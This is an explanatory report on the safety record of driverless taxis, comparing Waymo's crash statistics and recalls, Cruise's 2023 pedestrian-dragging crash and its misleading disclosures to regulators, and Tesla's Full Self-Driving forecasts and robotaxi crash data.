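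The result doesn't depend heavily on that last adjustment. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's 0.67 would still be 74% lower. The first row is less robust because it depends on police reports, and Waymo records the severity as unknown when it can't obtain one. Three more serious crashes would cut the reduction from 95% to about 90%, which would still be very good.

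The benefit varies by city, from 65% fewer injury crashes in Los Angeles to 90% fewer in San Francisco. The human benchmark is 2.49 injury crashes per million miles in Los Angeles and 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's own rate differs much less between the two cities. Errors in the benchmark could therefore change the city results substantially. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, because a cautious car can do little about the driver behind it.

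Critics object that Waymo's staff carried out most of this research, although it uses crash reports that companies must file with the federal government, so outsiders can repeat it. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also complain the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Another objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars with bad brakes, so Waymo's cars could beat it without being safer than a sober driver in a new car.

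In a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) used insurance claims to partly answer the last objection. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety equipment. Both comparisons still include drunk drivers, and it's debatable whether they should be excluded, since they are among the drivers a robotaxi might replace.

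There is a strong case that Waymo's cars are safer than average human drivers when measured by injuries on city streets. Plausible corrections would reduce this advantage but not eliminate it.

### Failures without a crash

A car can drive dangerously for a long time before it hits anyone. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall, in the form of a software update, for about 3,000 vehicles because some had passed stopped school buses with red lights flashing and stop arms out, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Austin's school district had by then reported about 20 such incidents, several of them after Waymo had changed the software to prevent them. Two federal agencies, the road safety regulator NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board, opened investigations. NHTSA opened another after a Waymo hit a child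 near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that the car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6.

None of the school bus incidents in Austin appears in the crash table, because nobody was hit. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that a lower average risk is not enough because of omissions like this. A human driver who keeps passing school buses can't defend himself by pointing out how rarely he crashes, and they think a company's cars should have to meet the same duty of care.

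Waymo's recalls show some of the rare situations that its cars have handled badly. The first, in early 2024, followed two collisions in Phoenix. A truck was towing a pickup at an odd angle, and a Waymo misjudged where the pickup would go and hit it. A few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Later recalls dealt with a telephone pole, then gates and chains across roads, then school buses. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in 2026 because some had driven into standing water. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 over freeway construction zones. Any one driver rarely encounters these situations, but a fleet covering 4 million miles a week encounters all of them.

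The two cars in Phoenix also illustrate a risk that human drivers don't pose in the same way. Thousands of identical cars will tend to repeat the same mistake wherever the same conditions occur, until somebody changes the software.

### Remote help, empty miles and cost

Waymo's cars can request advice from staff, though no one is assigned to watch each car. When a car can't tell whether a lane is closed, it sends a question and its camera views to a staff member, who might confirm the closure or suggest a way round. The car still does the driving. In California, Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for help in the third quarter of 2026, or one about every 200 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, while collisions per million miles fell by about 40%, to 6.0. Waymo seems to be reducing collisions faster than it is reducing its cars' need for advice.

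The stops average 73 an hour across the state, which a small staff can handle. Waymo told the US Senate in early 2026 that it had about 70 people on duty at any time for a fleet of some 3,000 cars. The arrangement relies on cars needing help at different times. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some sent staff a request to confirm first. Each request was reasonable, but so many arrived at once that the answers came late, and cars stood still at intersections and blocked traffic.

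The cost of running the service also depends on miles that nobody pays for. The share of Waymo's California miles without a rider rose from 41.1% to 47.9% in one quarter, so the cars went from driving 1.7 miles for each mile with a passenger to 1.9. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may have been preparing new areas, or that cars were badly placed while freeway service was only partly back. The data don't show which explanation is right. Empty driving also adds to the staff's work, since requests for help depend on miles driven, not on the number of rides.

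People still clean the cars and plug them in to charge. Dolgov said the sixth-generation sensors cost a fraction of what the previous set did, about the same as an advanced driver-assistance system. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, so it can afford to run the service before it makes money, but it hasn't disclosed whether current fares cover the full cost of a ride.

Waymo's growth has been fast but uneven. Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and eWeek's article estimated they would probably reach a million by early 2026 if the pace held. They reached half that, and UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, relaying a December 2026 TechCrunch report, still puts the figure at more than 500,000 paid rides a week, now across 15 markets. In California, rides fell over the summer, then reached a record 357,000 a week in September, only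 8% above April's peak. At the end of October, Waymo began adding nearly 250 square miles to its service areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

### The freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. When Dolgov's interviewer suggested a few months later that highway driving was "all nailed", Dolgov disagreed. He said that not much happens on a freeway most of the time, but that complicated events still occur and their consequences are worse. A car at 65 miles an hour has nearly seven times the kinetic energy of the same car at 25. Dolgov also said he saw no gaps in the core technology.

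In April and May 2026, Waymo cars failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones on freeways in Arizona and California. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that the car sped up past construction signs and lights with police behind it. He said he thought he and his fiancée were going to die. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May, changed the software through the June recall and began returning to freeways at the end of July.

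On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo pointed out that the construction zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and suspended freeway rides in its other cities as well.

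The department stressed that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May. In trained software, a fault may be a weakness across thousands of arrangements of cones, signs and workers, and training on some of them doesn't necessarily fix the rest. Construction zones aren't especially rare, and Waymo's cars had by then spent years driving around roadworks on city streets. The problem may be the combination of roadworks with freeway speeds and layouts, though Waymo hasn't published a cause.

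The ban lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. The cars still carry passengers on city streets with nobody at the wheel, and the company is again testing on freeways with safety drivers.

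## Cruise: one rare failure and the end of a driverless service

California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, Waymo's main rival, in October 2023, three weeks after a single crash. Cruise never again carried passengers without a safety driver.

Kyle Vogt and Dan Kan founded Cruise in San Francisco in 2013, and General Motors (GM) bought it three years later. Cruise started driverless rides in the city in September 2021 and began charging for them in June 2022. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, forecast that Cruise could generate $50 billion in revenue by 2030, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

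On 10 August 2023, state regulators allowed Cruise and Waymo to sell rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, injuring the car's passenger. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the city, to at most 50 cars by day and 150 by night.

That September, Cruise reported that over its first million driverless miles, its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, and 74% fewer collisions with a risk of meaningful injury. A million miles is too few to estimate the rate of serious injuries well. By October the fleet had driven just over five million miles. Human drivers would have about one serious-injury crash over that distance, at the rate implied by Waymo's later comparison. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would therefore have about a one-in-three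 chance of having no such crash.

Cruise's cars also relied heavily on remote staff. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that workers had to help them every 2.5 to five miles, though Vogt said many of the requests were quick and precautionary. Waymo's cars needed help about every 200 miles in 2026, but the two companies may not count help in the same way.

Cruise had already recalled its software twice before the October crash. *Software may cause improper ads response* (2022) describes a fault in left turns across oncoming traffic. *Ads software error may cause crash* (2023) describes a fault in predicting how vehicles that bend in the middle would move. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* records that one of its cars hit a city bus on 23 March that year. The first recall covered 80 copies of the driving system, the second covered 300, and the one after the October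 crash covered 950. If mileage grew in proportion, the fleet was encountering each rare situation about twelve times as often as it had 15 months earlier.

### The crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause of the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports but blacked out parts of Exponent's. The safety engineer Koopman (2024) merged the two reports' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

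At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street. After their light turned green, a woman started across the far side of the junction against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds before (−) or after the Cruise car hit her | What happened |
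|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | She crosses the Cruise car's lane while it accelerates from 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software commands the Cruise car, now at 19.1 mph, to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel then runs over her |
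| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

The software correctly identified and tracked the woman as she crossed. It used a learned model to predict her path and the Nissan's, and checked whether either would conflict with the Cruise car's. It didn't check whether the Nissan might hit her, although their predicted paths pointed to a collision almost two seconds before it happened.

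After the Nissan struck her, the software tracked her only intermittently. It last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact, and it braked because something unidentified was in the road ahead.

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely if it had begun braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. It travelled about 15 feet in the roughly half a second before it began braking. A human driver would probably have hit her too, since people typically need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect.

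Koopman objects that the comparison starts too late. The car more than doubled its speed while the woman was in its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down when approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk. It then kept going at about 18 miles an hour while she was stranded in the next lane. A more cautious driver would have had a better chance of stopping.

### Why the car moved again

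Exponent and Koopman agree about what an attentive person would have done after the impact, which is stop and find out what the car had hit. In the Cruise car, that choice fell to a part of the software called the collision detection subsystem, which worked in three steps:

1. It detected that something had touched the car. This was correct.
2. It estimated which side of the car had taken the impact, using the positions of tracked objects just beforehand. The car's own body hid most of the woman from the lidar sensors, which could see only a raised leg bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.
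3. It chose a response. The software rated this side impact as less severe than a frontal one, so it told the car to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to end a pullover, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position and drove on to find another.

A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them. A safeguard meant for mechanical trouble finally stopped the car. As her body resisted the car's motion, one rear wheel turned at a different speed from the others, and the software treated this as a loss of driving ability. Without that safeguard, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

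Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The components mostly worked as designed, but they used a wrong position and a wrong map. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, meaning the design can't cope with the situation. Someone counting coding mistakes, as Adams did at IBM, could miss it.

Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. San Francisco officials had complained repeatedly about stalled Cruise cars. But pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car or caught against it, and the software had no reliable way to check.

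When choosing how to respond to a collision, Cruise's software treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. That was also a reason for caution, but the car drove on after the collision.

Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after any detected collision. The Cruise car waited a twentieth of a second. Staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. According to notes of a later interview, one of them had seen the woman on the hood. A ten-second wait would do almost no harm after a minor bump, and here it would probably have prevented the dragging.

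The recall made a narrower change, to the collision detection subsystem. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) says that with the update, the car would have stayed where it was after the impact. The update didn't change how the car approached pedestrians or how soon it braked. The regulator NHTSA had investigated whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. It closed the investigation with this recall.

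Cruise spent three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to see how often the problem might recur. It estimated that without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. If so, the chance of such a crash in Cruise's first five million miles was between 5% and 39%. Cruise may have been unlucky, or it may have underestimated the risk. At the estimated rate, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in 2026, would have such a crash every 2.5 to 25 weeks on average.

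### What Cruise told regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before the company briefed officials later that day. Safety engineers also asked that day whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. Vogt and his chief operating officer decided against it because of the cars' overall safety record, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

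Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video without describing what happened in it. In three of the four meetings, a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Notes from the preparation for the NHTSA meeting call the dragging the "biggest issue". In the fourth meeting, the video played properly, and San Francisco officials quickly asked why the car had moved again.

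Cruise also kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. Its first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, as the agency later stated.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying it had learned of the second movement from another agency rather than from Cruise. Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*, reports that California regulators also said the cars posed a danger to public safety. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations in every city.

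Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found that the evidence didn't establish an intent to mislead them. The firm interviewed only Cruise's employees and contractors. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that GM was also the firm's client and that the report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions.

The finding on intent looks weaker after Cruise's admission in November 2024. The U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* a criminal charge against the company for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise paid $500,000 under an agreement that let it avoid prosecution if it met certain conditions for three years.

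Cruise had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and the California Public Utilities Commission $112,500. The woman, whose injuries were life-threatening, reached a multimillion-dollar settlement with GM, according to ArcaMax. Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and cut 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

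The official penalties came to about $2.1 million, which is what Cruise lost about every eleven hours in the third quarter of 2024. Its loss for that quarter was $435 million, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Cruise robotaxi criminal fine falsify report pedestrian* (2024).

Cruise resumed driving with safety drivers on 14 May 2024 (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, 2024). That August it recalled its older software again, because cars could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist came up behind (*Software may cause unexpected braking*, 2024). On 10 December GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, moved the technical work to driver assistance for private cars.

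### How much the long tail explains

The sequence of events at Market Street was rare. Another car threw a woman into the lane, she landed where the sensors could barely detect her, and the map was wrong at that spot. Ordinary test driving was very unlikely to produce this combination. Cruise's four recalls also each had a different cause, as expected if failures come from a long tail of rare problems.

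But engineers didn't have to foresee the Nissan to prepare for this danger. A person can end up under a car in many ways, including a fall from a bicycle, and in every case the car should stay still. By planning for the dangerous outcome instead of each possible cause, engineers can guard against many rare events with one rule. Cruise's software had no adequate rule of this kind, although the danger was foreseeable. The crash is therefore weaker evidence that the long tail of rare events is unmanageable than its odd details suggest.

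Koopman thinks another major accident involving a driverless vehicle is inevitable, but he thinks Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging was arguably the main reason it had to shut down. This is plausible, since Cruise had a software fix ready when it filed its recall a month after the crash. If it had grounded the fleet and explained the dragging on the first morning, it might have been back on the road within months. Waymo kept its city service after its freeway ban, though nobody had been hurt in the incidents that led to the ban.

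Candour alone might not have saved Cruise's permits, because California also considered the cars unsafe. Koopman believes that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, and cites its many earlier incidents with emergency crews. The cars' frequent use of remote help also suggests that they were far less mature than Waymo's later ones. A better-run Cruise would have had a good chance of surviving this crash, but it would still have needed years of reliability work and an owner willing to pay for it.

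## Tesla: from "feature complete" in 2019 to unsupervised rides in 2026

Cruise and Waymo paid safety drivers to watch their cars until the companies thought the software could drive unsupervised. Tesla instead sold its software to car owners, who had to supervise it, and planned to make supervision unnecessary through later updates.

In October 2016 Tesla began selling an option called Full Self-Driving (FSD) and posted a video of a car driving from a house to the company's headquarters. In a caption, Tesla claimed that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Ashok Elluswamy, who now leads Tesla's self-driving work, testified in 2022 that the team had mapped the route beforehand and that drivers had taken over during practice runs. A test car had also hit a fence while parking itself.

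### What Musk meant by "feature complete"

In February 2019, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said on an investor's podcast that he was certain that within the year a Tesla would pick up its owner in a parking lot and drive to the destination without intervention (Newcomb, 2019, *Tesla’s Self-Driving Cars Are Almost Ready to Pick You Up*).

He was more careful on a call with reporters at the end of that month. He said FSD would be "feature complete" by the end of the year, but drivers would still have to pay attention. Green Car Reports (2019) adds that he didn't expect it to be reliable until Tesla's cars had driven one billion or even ten billion miles with it.

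Musk's description of the trip then became weaker. CleanTechnica's *Tesla On Track To Release "Feature Complete" Full Self Driving Solution* (2019) quotes him in October as saying that the car would drive from home to work, under supervision, "most likely without interventions". Jalopnik's *Elon Musk* (2020) reports that by January 2020 he gave it only "some chance" of doing so and said that feature complete "doesn't mean features are working well". A car that needs help on 19 commutes out of 20 would meet that definition.

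Musk described three stages:

1. The car can drive itself most of the time, but a person supervises and sometimes intervenes. This is feature complete.
2. Tesla thinks the car is safe enough to drive without supervision.
3. Regulators are convinced as well.

He therefore distinguished feature completeness from reliability, but his dates left little time to get from one to the other. In April 2019, he forecast the first robotaxis for 2020. In August 2019, the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla has a huge incentive to deploy self-driving tech* estimated that more than 200,000 buyers had paid for FSD. If each had driven 12,000 miles a year, all with the software on, they would have covered one billion miles in five months but needed four years to cover ten billion. A 2020 launch was therefore consistent with only the low end of Musk's range.

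| Forecast | Date given | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-complete software for selected customers | end of 2019, later 2020 | October 2020 |
| Owners can safely sleep on the way | around the end of 2020 | owners still have to supervise in December 2026 |
| First robotaxis | 2020 | June 2025 with a monitor in the car, January 2026 without |
| Owners rent out their own cars as robotaxis | part of the 2019 robotaxi plan | Tesla now expects the first around the second quarter of 2027 |

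Tesla released the feature-complete software about ten months after the original date, and its first robotaxis without monitors came at least five years late. It makes sense that the second delay was longer, because engineers can list the functions a system is missing but can't list all the rare situations it will have to handle.

Tesla had a financial reason to aim at a milestone defined by features. The Los Angeles Times estimated that buyers had paid between $600 million and more than $1 billion for FSD, and Tesla could count some of that as revenue only when it released more features. This may also have encouraged optimism, though it doesn't prove that Musk disbelieved his dates.

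### From separate features to one network

In 2019 Tesla's software could keep a car in its lane on a highway, follow a route from on-ramp to off-ramp, and drive slowly across a parking lot to its owner. It couldn't yet handle traffic lights, stop signs and turns on city streets. Tesla released a version with these features to a small group of customers in October 2020, and by the end of 2022 every North American owner who had paid for Full Self-Driving (FSD) could use it.

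In those versions, neural networks identified lanes and objects, and programmers wrote much of the code that decided what the car should do. Version 12, which reached most customers in early 2024, used a single network for city driving. Engineers trained it on millions of video clips to turn camera images directly into steering, braking and acceleration. Tesla said the network replaced more than 300,000 lines of handwritten code. People in the industry call such a system *end-to-end*.

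Musk had shown an early build of version 12 in August 2023, in a live video of a drive of about 45 minutes. He took over once, when the car began to drive through a red light. By the 3/p rule, even a drive of that length with no failures would only have supported a claim of less than one failure every 15 minutes.

Tesla's reliability record also didn't carry over to the new network. The network replaced the old driving code, including the repairs made to it, so earlier miles were useful mainly as training data. Musk's threshold of one to ten billion miles assumed more continuous improvement than Tesla had.

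### Ten billion supervised miles

*5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026) reports that Tesla's cars had driven more than 16 billion kilometres (about 10 billion miles) with FSD by October 2026. That is the top of Musk's range and 36 times the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation. Yet Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* still warns owners, "Do not become complacent," and says the software doesn't replace them as the driver.

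Those miles measure how safely a person and the software drive together, and the combination can be very safe even when the software alone isn't. If the car drifts towards a parked truck and the owner grabs the wheel, the record shows no crash.

Owners also choose where to use the software, and many switch it on for easy highways and off at confusing junctions. Tesla claims seven times fewer collisions with FSD than without it, but only five times fewer away from highways, so the mix of roads affects the result.

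Drivers' attention is harder to measure, but it may decline as the software improves, and they may then prevent a smaller share of its failures. In experiments the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watching a clock-like dial for occasional double jumps of the hand missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. A driver whose car makes a mistake once every two months has much less reason to keep watching than one whose car makes a mistake every day, and may be slower to react when one happens.

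*Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* reports that Tesla counts a collision against FSD even if the driver or the system switched it off up to five seconds before impact. This addresses the common suspicion that Tesla's figures leave out crashes in which FSD hands over at the last moment. The count doesn't measure how many crashes drivers prevented.

#### From interventions to crashes

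Suppose that drivers intervene once every *M* miles, that a share *q* of those interventions prevents a crash, and that crashes still happen under supervision at a rate *s* per mile. If nothing else changes when the driver leaves, the crash rate becomes

q/M + s.

We set *M* to 2,000 miles, an invented figure. For *s*, we use about 1.6 million miles as the distance between supervised crashes. That is seven times the average American driver's distance between minor collisions, which Electrek (2026) reports Tesla puts at 229,000 miles.

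| Share of interventions that prevent a crash | Miles per crash without a driver | Compared with the average driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 20,000 | 12 times as many crashes |
| 1 in 100 | 178,000 | about 30% more |
| 1 in 1,000 | 890,000 | about a quarter as many |

The same record of interventions is consistent with anything from a dangerous car to an excellent one, depending on *q*, which nobody can observe directly. Most interventions have other causes. The driver may dislike the lane, be embarrassed about holding up traffic, or be unwilling to wait to see whether the car has detected a cyclist.

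A higher *M* doesn't necessarily mean the software has improved, either. A nervous driver who doubles the number of interventions by adding unnecessary ones halves both *M* and *q*, so the estimate stays the same. If drivers become too relaxed to notice small mistakes, *M* rises even though the software hasn't improved, and the remaining interventions are more likely to have prevented crashes.

Engineers can estimate *q* by replaying each intervention in a simulator with the driver's action removed. The estimate depends on how the simulated cyclist reacts and on whether the record includes near misses in which the driver did nothing.

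Crashes under supervision are also increasing. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted federal reports of crashes in which an airbag opened while Tesla's driver assistance was in use. In the first nine months of 2026, these crashes rose 160% to 536 on highways and 186% to 414 on other roads. The share of miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42% over roughly the same period, which explains a little of the increase. For the crash rate on each type of road to have stayed the same, total mileage would have had to grow to between two and a half and three times its earlier level.

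Subscriptions to FSD grew 67% in a year, to 1.74 million, according to MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026). Mileage may have grown faster, since subscribers can use the software more often and some owners bought it outright. The crash rate per mile has therefore probably risen, but the cause could be harder trips, newer users or less attentive ones. The rise doesn't establish the claim in the newsletter's headline that supervised driving has become less safe than human driving.

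### Rides without a monitor

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car. On 22 January 2026 it began running some cars without one. These cars use a modified version of FSD, and their miles provide some evidence of how the software performs without a supervising driver on board.

On Tesla's July earnings call, the analyst Colin Langan asked why the driverless fleet still had only dozens of cars, according to Live in the Future. Elluswamy replied that miles were growing exponentially but the growth was still at an early stage. He claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*).

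The fleet then grew quickly. On 3 September Tesla announced that it had passed one million unsupervised miles, with service in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). In the San Francisco Bay Area, California's rules still required a person in the car. That day Tesla also started carrying passengers in the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals.

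By 17 November Tesla had registered 1,507 driverless vehicles in Texas, 186 more than Waymo, although a registered car may not be carrying riders. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) adds that Model Ys in Dallas had been running round the clock with no one in the driver's seat since 11 November.

On 2 December Tesla claimed ten million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total included supervised miles. A counter on Tesla's website had shown 3.6 million driverless miles on 25 October. To reach ten million without supervised miles, the fleet would have had to average 1.2 million a week, about twice its recent pace. A fleet growing this fast could have done that, but the announcement is poor evidence that it did, because it doesn't define "autonomous" miles.

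The service also has a narrow operating domain. In October Tesla was still planning to extend it to faster roads, more kinds of weather and all hours of the day. Passengers have had trouble with availability too. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes a reporter in Dallas who took nearly two hours to make a five-mile trip that normally takes 20 minutes by car.

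Tesla's remote staff can drive its cars, whereas Waymo's advise the software. Motorhead counted five crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them after January 2026. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed by itself. In one of the earlier crashes, the car went over a curb and hit a metal fence. "Unsupervised" therefore means that no monitor is on board, and remote staff drove an unknown number of the unsupervised miles.

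ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026) reports that Elluswamy saw "a clear path" to millions of vehicles in October. He also said the main obstacles were still technical but might become mostly regulatory in the first half of 2027. The Cybercab already faces a legal obstacle because US rules generally require a brake pedal, which it lacks. According to cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* (2026), a manufacturer can get an exemption for at most 2,500 vehicles a year, but Tesla hadn't applied for one.

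### Which crashes count

In February 2026, Electrek calculated that Tesla's Austin robotaxis had crashed 14 times in about 800,000 miles, or once every 57,000 miles. Tesla had published a mileage figure only up to November, so Electrek extrapolated the rest. A monitor who could prevent crashes was on board for nearly all of those miles.

Even with only 14 crashes, chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. The 95% interval runs from one crash every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000, while Tesla's own figure for human drivers is one minor collision every 229,000 miles. By that figure, the robotaxis crashed four times as often as human drivers. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) instead used the rate of police-reported crashes, about one per 500,000 miles, and by that measure the robotaxis crashed nearly nine times as often. Fortune (2026) brought the estimate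 to a much larger audience.

The weakness of the crash counts is that they include minor contacts, which companies have to report to NHTSA but a human driver would rarely report to anyone. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), which the site drafted with AI and then edited, describes one Cybercab that drove into a water-filled pothole in a parking lot at 5 miles an hour and another that was hit from behind by a pickup while stopped in traffic. Across all 43 robotaxi reports, the median speed just before the crash was 1 mile an hour. In Grzelewski's *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (2026), the transport analyst David Zipper cautioned that robotaxi and human crash risks couldn't yet be compared.

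Tesla made such comparisons harder by having NHTSA black out its descriptions of robotaxi crashes until May 2026. Five months after filing its report on a July 2025 crash, Tesla also added an injury and a hospital visit to it.

The 43 reports include 24 driverless crashes between May and September. Motorhead described a surge in August and September, but as Electrek (2026) had pointed out earlier, a monthly count means little without the miles driven. Tesla's announcements allow a rough estimate:

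| Period in 2026 | Driverless miles, estimated | Reported crashes | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January to 31 July | 450,000 | 9 | 50,000 |
| August | 500,000 | 9 | 56,000 |
| September | 1,000,000 | 6 | 167,000 |

By this estimate, the collision rate fell by about two thirds in September, although late reports could still raise the September figure. That figure is close to Waymo's third-quarter rate in California, which was one collision per 166,000 miles. The comparison is weak because Waymo drove 33 million miles there, on different roads, and the two sets of reports may use different definitions of a collision.

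In October, Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report, which covers 3.1 million driverless miles up to October 18. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) gives the report's figures. The last column below shows the probability that human drivers would have no such crash over the same distance, given Tesla's estimate of their crash rate.

| Type of crash | Robotaxis | Human drivers, estimated by Tesla | Chance of zero at the human rate |
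|---|---|---|---|
| Someone injured | 0 | 9.1 | 0.01% |
| An airbag opened | 0 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Hit a pedestrian or cyclist | 0 | 0.52 | 59% |

The record on pedestrians and cyclists gives almost no information, since ordinary drivers would more likely than not have done just as well. The 380,000 miles that Tesla celebrated in July were also too few to be informative, because drivers at the human injury rate would have had a one-in-three chance of injuring nobody over that distance. The injury figure for 3.1 million miles looks like much stronger evidence.

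Tesla counts an injury only when the robotaxi made the first contact. It left out a crash in which a vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi, although an occupant of the vehicle that hit the SUV went to hospital. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. Tesla's estimate for human drivers comes to 2.9 injury crashes per million miles, which is within the range of Waymo's city benchmarks. Those benchmarks include crashes that other drivers started. If Tesla's estimate does too, Tesla compared all of the human injury crashes with only some of its own.

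Including the hospital case wouldn't overturn the result, because drivers with the estimated human rate of injury crashes would have only about a 1 in 900 chance of having one or none. A larger uncertainty is whether that rate applies to the slow streets where the robotaxis mostly drive. Still, both sets of data most likely mean that the cars have minor collisions fairly often but have so far rarely hurt anyone.

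Some dangerous driving appears in neither set. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) reports that NHTSA was looking into complaints that the robotaxis had broken speed limits near schools, without hitting anyone.

### Is driver assistance a "false summit"?

Tesla argues that its customers' cars encounter rare situations far more often than a robotaxi fleet can. An event that happens once in ten million miles would have occurred about 1,000 times in Tesla's ten billion miles, but only 27 times in Waymo's 271 million. A network that learns from recordings of such events could in principle drive anywhere without detailed maps. It would also run on cheap cars, because Tesla uses only cameras. The company is offering the Cybercab to selected private buyers at $29,990, plus $299 a month for the software.

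Waymo made the opposing case in August 2026 in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. The company calls improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone a "false summit". It argues that software matures only when it is solely responsible for driving, because a supervising human may unconsciously smooth over new situations. It also considers its extra sensors, maps and separate checking software necessary for safe driving at scale.

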